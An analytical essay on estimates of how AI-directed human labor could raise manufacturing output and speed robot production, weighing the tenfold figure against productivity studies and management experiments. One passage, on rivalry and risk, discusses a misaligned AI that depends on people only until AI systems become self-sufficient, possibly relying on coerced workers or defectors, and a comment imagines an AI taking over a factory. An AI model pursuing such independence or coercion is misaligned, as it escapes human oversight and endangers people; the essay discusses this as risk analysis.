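# Estimates of how AI-directed human labor would speed up robot manufacturing

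## What are these estimates trying to measure?

AI-directed human labor is physical work that people do while AI systems plan it, coordinate it and instruct the workers. Several analysts expect a period in which much of industry runs this way. AI could by then do most cognitive work, but robots capable of replacing manual workers would still be scarce, so people would build the first large robot factories under AI instruction. The analysts estimate how much more workers and firms would produce in that period, how fast robot production would grow, and how soon the machines could operate without human labor. They mostly assume that AI this capable exists and estimate its later effects on factories.

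Capable robots are scarce today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Shipments have grown considerably since then. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). These counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide totals of 19,100 and more than 22,000 from two research firms, as well as a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. All of these numbers are tiny compared with the billions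 of people who do physical work. Industrial arms are much more common, at roughly 570,000 a year, but *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost.

### Three stages

Most of this discussion relies on a scheme from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes rapidly accelerating growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labor, and divides the path there into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, a caution that applies to every number in it.

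In the first stage, AI-directed human labor, AI systems take over directing production while people still do most of the physical work. Output rises by what Davidson and Hadshar call a moderate factor before the limits of the human body constrain it.

The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines replace the people. The factories can then reproduce as a system, with machines making parts for machines that make parts for further machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the early robots may be humanoids because most existing equipment suits human operators, with more specialized shapes taking over later.

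The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at very small scales. The reasoning is that small things reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies in days, while rats need about six weeks in good conditions.

The stages have no sharp boundaries. Davidson and Hadshar expect the human share of physical work to fall gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have the strongest advantage over machines. They also say that no stage is inevitable, since people may decide to stop.

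The human stage should come first mainly because it requires only cognitive advances. Davidson and Hadshar think cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work because the most important tasks, such as AI research, cover a narrower range, people have left far more records of how they do them (documents, meeting notes, possibly screen recordings), and the systems don't have to work reliably in the physical world. A newly trained AI system can also run as millions of copies at once, whereas manufacturing the first million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. Human workers already exist, can walk, grip and climb, and need only a phone to connect to an AI.

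Others have described a similar arrangement. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as a possible step before robots do the welding. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises the case of laborers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is much more skeptical about robots than Cotra, agrees that such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he does not think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. Davidson and Hadshar similarly write that the rollout could in principle be quick but would in practice depend on human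 adaptability and regulation, and that higher output might mean less freedom for workers.

One commenter on the LessWrong posting of *The industrial explosion* questioned whether there would be a human stage worth measuring, asking why an AI would go through the clunky process of instructing people when it could take over an old factory and repurpose existing drones. This seems right for some kinds of work. Where the machines already exist in large numbers and lack only a competent controller, better AI could skip the human stage altogether. Another commenter gave the example of Tesla, which needs better software more than it needs more cars. The objection is much less convincing for the jobs Lee lists, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or moving through crawl spaces to connect them, because there is no stock of idle machines that could do them. Lee also notes that a cheap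 specialized robot can often do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts beside it, so people in the first stage would probably fill the gaps between machines more than they would work in crowds with hand tools.

A different objection is that a superintelligent AI might skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility, as does Cotra. Estimates based on factories and workforces would then be irrelevant, since they apply only if building things still takes ordinary engineering.

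### How AI direction would raise output

The estimates assume that manual workers today produce much less than they could. People doing similar jobs differ in how much they produce, and even the most productive may not be near the physical limit. Davidson and Hadshar propose three ways AI could close this gap.

One is real-time advice. Workers wear sensors, which could be as simple as a phone with its camera and microphone on, and an AI system follows what they do and tells them how to do it better. A person fitting a motor into a robot's leg might hear that the next bolt goes in before the bracket, or that the last one is loose. Something like the error-checking part already exists. *一线调查 被AI重塑的工厂* (谢, 2026), a *China Youth Daily* report, describes a visit to a Yuchai engine plant in southern China where industrial cameras cover every manual position in the workshop. They track the worker's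 motions, the tools and the order of assembly to catch parts that are wrong, missing or backwards. Preventing mistakes this way falls some way short of coaching an average worker up to the level of the best one.

The second mechanism improves the process rather than the individual worker. An AI system with records of thousands of workers doing the same job could find which layout, sequence or tool works best and change the whole factory, or a whole industry, to match. Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* (2026) describes an early version at Nissan's plant in Canton, Mississippi. The system uses cameras to compare each worker with what Nissan calls the "golden cycle", an ideal version of the job that fixes the order of the parts, the time and the movements. When it flags a departure, managers and engineers investigate and may coach the worker,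 move them to another job or rebuild the workstation. People still decide what to change at Canton, whereas the estimates assume that AI both observes the work and makes those decisions.

Third, AI could coordinate many people on one complicated project by tracking all of them at once and revising the plan as things change. Suppose the steel for a new factory arrives four days late. Several crews stand idle while a human site manager finds out and makes calls. An AI planner that knew where every crew and delivery was could reassign everyone within minutes. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms, but possibly the most important for building robot factories, because construction trades so often have to wait for one another.

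All three depend on the AI knowing what good work looks like, which Lee's remarks on tacit knowledge call into question. He asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it could take decades, because so much of the skill consists of knowing which settings a particular machine needs. An AI that had only read the textbooks would therefore give poor instructions. Cotra replies that companies will have a profit motive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by trial and error. The sensors support her argument, since a camera on an expert's chest records some of what the textbooks leave out, but they help only while the experts are still at work and willing to wear one.

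### Multipliers and growth rates, production and stock

These estimates can seem to agree or conflict when they do not if readers confuse an output multiplier with a growth rate, or the production rate with the robot stock. An output multiplier is the factor by which output rises over today's level as a one-time gain, while a growth rate compounds. The production rate is the number of robots made per year, and the robot stock is the number of working robots in existence.

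Suppose a country made 10,000 robots last year and has 20,000 in total, and assume for now that robots never wear out. In one scenario, AI direction quadruples factory output within a year but raises it no further. In the other, production doubles every year.

| Year | Made that year, one-time fourfold gain | Stock, one-time fourfold gain | Made that year, yearly doubling | Stock, yearly doubling |
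|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 220,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 |

The one-time fourfold gain is ahead for the first two years, but by the fifth year it is behind by nearly three to one, and the gap keeps widening. Production in this case is flat after the first year, so the stock keeps growing but at a slowing rate, by 67% in the second year and only 22% in the fifth. Wear also limits the stock. If each robot lasted four years, making a steady 40,000 a year could never support more than 160,000 working robots. Lee worries about humanoids that go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. Such failures would reduce the number of working robots but wouldn't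 show up in production figures.

The first stage produces a multiplier because, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers." Better direction gives a one-time increase in each person's output, and extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. When robots can do the work, the economy can produce its own workforce, and growth compounds. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a multiplier of about ten for the first stage and doubling times for the robots that follow. In their forum summary of *The industrial explosion*, they add that the tenfold increase could come within a few years. If it took five years, output would double about every 18 months during that period, and the growth would look the same as explosive growth until it stopped.

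If people under AI direction use their extra output to build robots, and those robots build more robots, the one-time gain makes compounding growth start sooner. But Davidson and Hadshar note that robots will long be so few compared with people that their doubling time is a poor guide to the growth of industry as a whole. Going from 50,000 useful robots to 100,000, for example, would barely affect the world economy.

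Published estimates measure different quantities. Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 humanoids is a production rate. Davidson and Hadshar's statement that the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years is about the stock, which consists mostly of industrial machines.

### Why the length of this stage matters

For economic growth, the length of the human stage determines when compounding can begin in earnest. Until then, Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories. Davidson and Hadshar add that some technologies cannot speed up until someone builds the physical infrastructure for experiments, and that new power plants and chip factories would help AI itself grow.

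The stage in which AI directs human labor matters for rivalry between states because a lead is worth very different amounts before and after that stage ends. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. That holds only for compounding growth. With a one-time multiplier, a country that starts two years late gets the same gain two years later, and the leader's advantage shrinks again. A large industrial workforce also counts for a lot while people supply the manual labor, but it may count for very little afterward. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which the number of people no longer affects growth, and countries that hold back face rivals with economies ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as large. A long human stage would therefore seem to favor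 populous manufacturing countries, and a short one to favor whoever leads in AI and robotics. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a related possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the one for industrial dominance.

AI itself is also a danger. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of people, has a practical reason to keep people alive as long as they run its power plants, mines and chip factories. That reason would disappear once a population of AI systems could survive and grow with no human help, as described in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). It could weaken well before then. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing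 defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that thousands could ever be enough, because a modern economy contains so many scattered jobs. AI direction of human workers would reduce AI's dependence on them in two ways. It would speed up the building of the robots that replace them, and even before those robots arrived it would make workers more interchangeable, because an AI that can talk an untrained person through a repair no longer needs the expert's cooperation.

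## Where does the estimate of a tenfold rise in output come from?

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate how much AI-directed human labor would raise output. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better-run organizations produce about three times as much, and output doubles again because people move from office jobs to manual ones. The product is 12, which they report as about 10.

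The tenfold estimate is for physical output across the economy, assuming today's technology and abundant AI that matches top human experts but does not surpass them. In the online discussion of the paper, one co-author allowed that the gain might not be one-time, because AI might, after years of work, discover ways of organizing companies that raise output more than a hundredfold. The term "one-time gain" would then be misleading.

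The paper's text and table derive the estimate slightly differently. In the text, Davidson and Hadshar first put the gap between average and best manual workers at 2 to 6 times, where the 6 seems to be a twofold gap between workers multiplied by a threefold gap between firms. They then say they should round this up because office workers will switch to manual jobs and AI might push people past the best human performance seen today. Only the job switching has a row in the table, so the tenfold figure includes no explicit allowance for AI coaching people past today's best. The figure is also slightly lower than the product of the factors behind it.

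### Better workers

Part of the evidence for the worker factor is that laborers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom, but only a third above the midpoint of $19.50. Pay also varies between cities and employers for reasons that have little to do with how fast people work, so the wage range is weak evidence for a doubling.

The better evidence comes from two studies of output that Davidson and Hadshar cite in a footnote. In the older one, published in 1983, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter found that one standard deviation of output was about 20% of the mean for a selection of mostly manual jobs. On a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of workers would then fall within 20% of the average, and a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar give this as the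 99.97th percentile, but on a normal distribution it is the 99.87th, or about one worker in 740. Either way, the calculation raises the average worker to the level of someone so productive that a factory of several hundred people might not have one. The figure is also extrapolated from a bell curve, since few workplaces are large enough to show how much a one-in-740 worker produces.

Later work by the same researchers suggests that the answer depends on how complex the job is. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) corrected earlier kinds of estimates for measurement error and for the narrow range of people who hold a given job. Excluding sales, they found standard deviations of about 19%, 32% and 48% of mean output in jobs of low, medium and high complexity. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would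 therefore produce about 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4 times the mean, so a factor of two fits work of medium complexity but is too high for the simplest work.

Hunter and colleagues use "complexity" to mean how much information the worker has to process, which is the part of the job that an AI would take over. This makes the estimate more plausible for fairly complicated jobs. An electrician may wire a control cabinet slowly because they have to work out what goes where, and an AI could tell them. In the simplest jobs, most of the remaining spread in output presumably reflects strength, dexterity, stamina and effort, and instructions through an earpiece can't transfer much of those. So the 1.6 for simple work may be harder to reach than the 2.0 for skilled work.

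The second study, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), analyzed 230 days of records from one British warehouse of a large retailer. The records cover 540 workers who moved products from delivery containers into storage. Each of the about 2.6 million transactions lists the worker, the product, the number of units and the seconds taken, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the worker from that of the product.

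The worker effects have a standard deviation of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies output by e^0.22, or about 1.25, and three multiply it by about 1.9, which matches the footnote. Sheveleva and colleagues also report a figure of 1.9, but theirs compares how much the workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles move, with products of average difficulty. If the spread is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the worker at the 90th percentile is only about 1.4 times as productive as the median worker. Reading the paper's headline 1.9 as the gap between average and best would therefore overstate what AI could gain by bringing everyone up to the 90th percentile.

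In the warehouse data, differences between workers explain only 12% of the variation in productivity on their own, while differences between products explain more than half. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive with the easiest tenth of products as with the hardest tenth. AI direction cannot close most of that gap, because somebody still has to unpack the awkward items. It might close a little of it by matching workers to products, since the statistical model fits better when it allows some workers to be especially good with some products. Sheveleva and colleagues had no data on how long people had been in the job, but some of the slow workers may have been new, since the average worker spent only 87 hours on this task during the whole period. Coaching could plausibly help novices a lot, but an experienced workforce would then have less to gain.

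This evidence measures the gap between workers but doesn't show that instruction can close it. In the discussion of the paper, one of the two Forethought researchers acknowledged that it was a bit unclear whether AI instruction alone could raise workers to the level of the best. Field experiments with managers and AI tools provide more direct evidence on that question.

### The dispute over fat tails

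The risk researcher David Manheim objected that the conclusion depends entirely on assuming a bell curve, which rules out a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few people produce many times the average. If manual work had such a tail, the best workers would be far more than twice as productive as the mean, and the tenfold estimate could be much too low. Manheim acknowledged that most measures of productivity cover kinds of performance that don't allow fat tails.

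Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who has published forecasts of robot production, replied that the studies he had seen usually find normally distributed output, even when they use objective measures. He said that clearly skewed distributions appear only in fairly elite knowledge work. He agreed that the true spread could be larger than the measured one, since a worker's own output doesn't include, for example, their effect on team morale.

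The estimate depends heavily on which productivity curve is used. In a separate calculation of how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself, Davidson and Hadshar cite O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), *The Best and the Rest*, a study that found very fat tails. By their reading, it implies that a person one standard deviation up is 2 times as productive as the median, a person two up is 7 times as productive, and a person three up is 25 times as productive. They use only the factor of 2. Their estimate of the rise in output also includes a doubling, but it comes from going three standard deviations out on a thin-tailed curve. Going three out on the fat-tailed curve instead would raise the overall estimate to 25 × 3 × 2 = 150.

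That would be a mistake, because O'Boyle and Aguinis sampled researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) included manufacturing in a follow-up, *Cumulative Advantage*, which examined 229 datasets to find out which conditions go with fat tails. Fat tails were more likely where workers had autonomy, where the work was complex, or where past success made further output easier, and less likely where output had a low ceiling. A travel agent with many loyal clients can book the next trip with less effort than a newcomer can, but an assembly worker takes about as long to fit the thousandth bracket as the hundredth, and the speed of the line limits how many anyone can fit. AI direction would reduce the worker's autonomy further. On this evidence, Todd is probably right about most factory jobs.

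However, the gap between top and average workers can be large even when the distribution has a thin tail. To support his reply, Todd linked to a research review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). It reports that in many regular jobs, which it places at the thin-tailed end, the top 10% of people produce about a quarter of all output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. Someone in the top 1% therefore produces three to four times the average, compared with only about 1.5 times on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. The jobs in the review are not all manual, so this doesn't show that the worker factor should be three or four, but it does show that people can agree with Todd about the shape of the distribution and still disagree considerably about the factor.

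A long tail in the records may also have nothing to do with the workers. In the British warehouse, productivity per transaction was 7.8 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, with a long tail to the right. Sheveleva and colleagues found that the products accounted for most of that tail and that the spread between workers was much too narrow to explain it. Luck can also produce a long tail, as in 80,000 Hours' example of a lottery, where the results are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance. An AI that studied the star performers in such data and taught everyone to copy them would gain very little.

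A better argument for expecting more than the measured spread is that AI direction could reduce mistakes. 80,000 Hours describes "o-ring production", named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which a product works only if every step goes right. If a robot arm takes 50 assembly steps and workers get each one right 98% of the time, only 36% of arms will be free of faults. If AI checking raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, that share rises to 78%, and the factory makes more than twice as many good arms without anyone working faster. Real factories catch and repair many faults along the way, so much of the gain would come from less rework, which studies that count units per hour could miss.

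Manheim's point also seems to apply better to organizations than to individuals. Nobody can lay ten times as many bricks as a good bricklayer, but an architect might redesign a building to need a tenth of the bricks, and the benefit would appear in the firm's productivity.

### Better-run firms

The threefold gain from better-run organizations is the largest of the factors. Davidson and Hadshar base it on a 2021 paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (apparently *Dispersion in Dispersion*), a McKinsey Global Institute report on American productivity, and the economist Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010). They use the standard deviations in these sources to calculate that a firm that improved by two standard deviations would produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much. The midpoint of that range is 2.7, so rounding to three is somewhat generous.

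*Dispersion in Dispersion* reviews research that finds large productivity gaps between firms, even within narrowly defined industries. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour, so a plant can score well on it by owning better machines. Total factor productivity compares output with all inputs, including machines, so it is a closer measure of how well a plant is managed. An AI that arrives without new equipment could close only the part of a gap that management causes.

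Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for the effect of machinery. They move firms up by two standard deviations, rather than the three they use for workers, because AI without advanced robotics would be slow to improve things like the quality of equipment. This allowance is larger than it looks, because if the causes of productivity are independent and add up on a logarithmic scale, two full standard deviations equal three standard deviations of what remains after removing causes that account for five-ninths of the variance. The threefold factor therefore already includes an adjustment similar to the one a critic might make to remove the effect of machinery.

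Standard deviations may be the wrong way to measure productivity differences between firms, though. Yang, Heinrich and colleagues show in *Measuring productivity dispersion* that value added per worker has heavy tails across firms and is negative for some. They fit the data with a Lévy alpha-stable distribution. Except in the special case where it reduces to the bell curve, that distribution has infinite variance, so a sample's standard deviation depends heavily on which extreme firms it happens to include. "Two standard deviations better" would then mean different amounts in different samples. The problem is less serious for studies that compare plants within one industry on a logarithmic scale, but it is another reason to treat the 1.7 and the 3.7 as rough.

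Firm size also matters, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Where large firms are also the more productive ones, the gap between the average firm and the top firm overstates what the economy could gain. Suppose an industry has two firms, one with 90 workers who each make 3 units a day and the other with 10 workers who each make 1. Bringing the second firm up to 3 units per worker raises total output from 280 units to 300, or 7%, because most people already work at the better firm. Comparing the top firm with the average firm, which makes 2 units per worker, would give a gain of 50%.

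The opposite holds where most people work in unproductive firms, as in many poor countries. A reader of the paper imagined a company that employs low-skilled workers in India, trains and directs them with AI, and makes large profits. The reader suspected that the gain across countries would exceed tenfold, although weak institutions might prevent it. Forethought agreed that the estimate compares people who do similar jobs in the same industry, that it makes more sense for the United States, and that it might be too conservative elsewhere. It added that output in other countries may have limits unrelated to the workers' ability. For example, an unreliable power supply could still limit output even if AI directed the workers well.

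### More manual workers

No study supports the last doubling. Davidson and Hadshar judge that moving many cognitive workers to manual labor "could easily be another 2X". This is reasonable enough, because if AI does the accounting, marketing and software, the people who used to do that work are free to do physical work, and AI direction lets them do it without years of training.

Another reader objected that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, which limits how much the manual workforce can grow. If manual workers make up a share *m* of the workforce and everyone else joins them, their number rises by a factor of 1/*m*. The shares below are illustrative.

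| Manual share of the workforce | Everyone else switches | Half of the others switch |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5x | 1.75x |
| 50% | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 70% | 1.4x | 1.2x |

The manual workforce can therefore double only where manual workers are at most half of all workers, and at exactly half, every office worker would have to move to manual work. Such a doubling might be conceivable in a rich country during a war, but it looks out of reach for the world as a whole.

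The same reader doubted that office workers would take manual jobs, because many would rather live on a lower income from unemployment benefits or a universal basic income. Higher pay could change their minds, but Davidson and Hadshar are unsure which way pay would move. Wages for physical work might rise because it is the one thing AI can't yet do, but an influx of new workers would push them back down. Pay differences might also shrink as workers became more interchangeable.

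The reader also saw subsistence farmers as a source of factory labor, since high wages could attract them while tractors took over the fields. They already do manual work, so this would raise output by moving them to more productive jobs, without increasing the total number of manual workers. It would also require building a great many tractors first.

### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each gain doesn't reduce the others. But the gains for workers and firms may partly overlap, and a shortage of machines may limit both.

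There is good evidence that they overlap. *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, links job records from American manufacturing plants to data on their productivity. Differences in tasks, skills and occupations explain a substantial share of the productivity gaps between plants. This suggests that some top firms are more productive because they have more capable people or divide the work better among them. If an AI had already raised every worker to the level of the best, it would have closed that part of the gap, and applying the threefold factor would count that gain twice.

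Matching people to jobs is a clear example of the overlap between the worker and firm factors. *The Matching Between Workers And Jobs Explains Productivity Differentials Across Firms* (VoxEU, 2022) reports that firms are more productive when they put employees in jobs that suit them, and that how well they do this depends on the quality and experience of their managers. If an AI moves a clumsy welder to inspection, where they excel, a study of workers would record a more productive worker, and a study of firms would record the same improvement as better management. Nobody has measured how large this overlap is for AI direction. If it were a third of the gap between firms on a logarithmic scale, the firm factor would fall from 3 to 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, and the total from 12 to about 8.

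The shortage of machines probably matters more. A second person at a lathe adds something, by fetching material or taking over during breaks, but not a second lathe's worth of parts. Economists often describe this with a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output equals *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6. Here *K* is physical capital, *L* is the effective amount of labor, and *A* stands for how well the firm combines them. The 0.6 is the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, and it also means that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%. The value is illustrative, as is the choice of function. The calculation then goes as follows:

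1. Workers who are twice as productive, and twice as many of them, make four times the effective labor.
2. With the stock of machines unchanged, four times the labor multiplies output by 4^0.6, which is about 2.3.
3. Better organization triples *A*, so output rises by 3 × 2.3, or about 7.

The total falls from 12 to about 7. A labor share of 0.5 would give 6, and a share of 0.7 would give about 8. To get back to 12, the economy would need four times as many machines, buildings and vehicles to match the fourfold increase in labor. It could build them eventually, and doing so is much of the purpose of the human stage, but it would not have them at the start.

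This may discount the worker factor too heavily. The studies behind that factor compared people who already worked with a given set of equipment, so the equipment must have allowed some of them to work twice as fast. If the shortage of machines limits only the gain from added workers, the total is 2 × 3 × 2^0.6, or about 9, close to the published figure. The right version depends on the work. A packer can work faster at the same table, but a furnace operator has to wait for the furnace.

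Extra workers could also run existing machines for longer. The reader who questioned the supply of manual workers noted that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, as do most mines, so more people would add little there. For light manufacturing, the reader quoted an AI model's estimate of about 100 operating hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so extra shifts could raise output by at most about 70%. But the finished goods need steel, plastic and copper from the plants and mines that already run around the clock. The reader concluded that AI-directed workers could not make ten times as much of today's products. However, a tenfold rise in the *value* of output seemed feasible to the reader if factories switched from cars and appliances to robots, which are worth far more for the material they contain. That would still help robot production, but it is a weaker claim than a tenfold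 rise in physical output.

The estimate changes as follows under these assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation | Output multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| As published, before rounding | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| High end of the cited studies, workforce doubles | 1.9 × 3.7 × 2 | 14 |
| Low end of the cited studies, workforce doubles | 1.6 × 1.7 × 2 | 5.4 |
| Workforce does not grow | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |
| Machines stay fixed | 3 × 4^0.6 | 6.9 |
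| Machines stay fixed, and a third of the firm gap overlaps with the worker gap | 2.1 × 2.3 | 4.8 |

Most of the corrections lower the estimate, and several could apply at once. The main arguments for a higher estimate are that AI might surpass the best human workers and managers, and that output in poor countries has more room to grow. No measurements support either argument yet. For a rich country in the first few years, a rise of roughly four to eight times seems easier to defend than a tenfold rise, though the uncertainty is wide enough that tenfold is not unreasonable.

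Davidson and Hadshar use a lower number when they estimate how quickly automated factories could reproduce with good AI management. Their factors for better workers and better-run firms would give 2 × 3 = 6, but they call a sixfold speed-up aggressive, given how hard it is to make new factories quickly, and assume 2 to 4 instead. That calculation concerns robots, but human crews would face the same difficulty. However well an AI runs the site, concrete needs time to cure and machine tools take months to arrive. The first robot factories are construction projects too, so their schedule probably depends more on the twofold to fourfold estimate than on the tenfold one.

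## Have managers or AI systems ever raised manual workers' output that much?

The tenfold estimate of what AI direction could achieve is based on existing gaps between workers and between firms. A few experiments have tried to close such gaps. In the most careful one on management, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly selected textile plants near Mumbai, starting in 2008. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year. By comparison, Davidson and Hadshar assume that better-run organizations will produce three times as much.

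### The Indian textile experiment

The study covered 17 firms that wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. The firms had about 270 employees each, which made them large by Indian standards. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, consultants spent about 15 days over one month at each plant in the experiment, including those in the comparison group, measuring performance and writing recommendations. They then spent about 15 days a month for another four months at the plants of the 11 treatment firms, helping to put 38 standard practices in place.

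Most of the practices were mundane, such as keeping the floor clear, servicing looms before they broke, and reviewing defects by type every day. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects, but none had a standard way to analyze the records and act on them. Checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the workforce.

Defects fell by about half and machines stood idle less often, so output rose by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms. Total factor productivity rose by 16.6%, more than output, because the plants also held less inventory and needed fewer people to mend cloth. Even with compounding, tripling productivity would take about seven successive gains of 16.6%.

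The comparison plants received the same kind of written recommendations without follow-up, and their use of the 38 practices rose by 12 percentage points. In the plants where the consultants stayed, it rose by 38 percentage points. An AI that only gives advice would probably achieve much less than one that follows up until the changes are made.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back in 2017 and found that much of the improvement had lasted (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). The treated plants had gone from using 25% of the practices to 60%, and had since slipped to 46%. Treated firms ran 51% more looms per employee than they would have without the consulting. Bloom and colleagues did not have the budget to measure output directly again, so they used the relationship between looms and output at other textile firms in the area to infer that output per worker was about 35% higher.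 They note that the economist Michela Giorcelli found a similar gain, 31% after ten years, at Italian firms that took part in American management training in the 1950s.

Extrapolating far beyond these figures can give a factor of three. In 2017 the treated plants used about 20 percentage points more of the practices than the comparison plants. If every 20 points multiplied output per worker by 1.35, going from a quarter of the practices to all of them would multiply it by about 3. The same calculation gives only about 1.6 with the first-year figures, a 17% productivity gain and a gap of about 26 points. The higher result depends on a number inferred from 17 firms, and it assumes that the practices the owners never adopted would raise output as much as the ones they did. That seems unlikely, since the owners started with the changes that were easiest or looked likely to bring the quickest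 gains.

Another problem with using the higher result is that the tenfold estimate is about physical output, while much of the long-run gain in India seems to have come from running the looms with fewer people. The point estimates are 16% more looms and roughly 23% fewer employees, though neither is statistically distinguishable from no change. MacDuffie and Pil's mid-1990s methods chapter, *The International Assembly Plant Study*, mentions a similar pattern in studies of American and Japanese carmakers, which found enormous differences in output per worker but almost none in output per unit of capital. Good management may therefore do much more to save labor than to raise output from existing machines. The workers it frees could build robot factories, but they would need new equipment first.

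### The car plant that nearly doubled its output

A factory in Fremont, California, came closer to the assumed factors. General Motors closed it in 1982, when its productivity and quality were among the worst in the company. Two years later it reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota ran, and 85% of the workers it hired had worked at the old plant. Within two years of starting up, it was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, according to *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992). *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* reports that the same labor force produced almost twice as many vehicles as before.

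Toyota changed both how individuals worked and how the plant was organized, so its near-doubling of output should be compared with the product of the worker and firm factors, 2 × 3 = 6. Even the near-doubling probably overstates the effect of better direction. Absenteeism fell from about 25% to 2.5%. If "the same labor force" means the same number of people on the payroll, better attendance alone would multiply output by 0.975/0.75, or 1.3, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. Everyone at the plant also agreed that they were working harder than before.

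The plant was also making a different car, a renamed Toyota Corolla. *Point/Counterpoint*, part of a debate comparing NUMMI with Volvo's Uddevalla plant, argues that NUMMI's workers would look much less productive if they had to assemble Volvos, because measured productivity also depends on product design, the precision of the parts and how fully a plant uses its capacity. NUMMI also went from one of the worst plants to the best, and an average plant has less room to improve.

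NUMMI is still useful evidence because its system resembles the AI-directed work in the estimates. Toyota's method broke each job down into its smallest movements and fixed their order, and everyone doing that job had to follow the sequence to the second. But the work teams wrote those sequences themselves, and workers could propose changes. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers, while NUMMI had none setting the methods. Adler thinks this participation partly explains why workers accepted such strict discipline. If an AI gave instructions through an earpiece and took no suggestions, workers might react more like those at the old plant, which had over 700 unresolved grievances when it closed.

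### What language models add to physical work

Few controlled tests have examined AI help with physical tasks, and most involve novices. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave them a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. That team finished seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and was about twice as fast on the tasks both completed.

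Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Wrong information online misled the unaided team, which gave up on the easiest method too early and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. However, the unaided team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball on its own.

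This was a single contest between two teams and could easily have gone differently. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the unaided team more than it would slow other people. More importantly, nearly all of the timed work was programming, so the twofold speed-up is some evidence of how quickly non-experts can get a machine running but very little evidence of how quickly they could assemble one.

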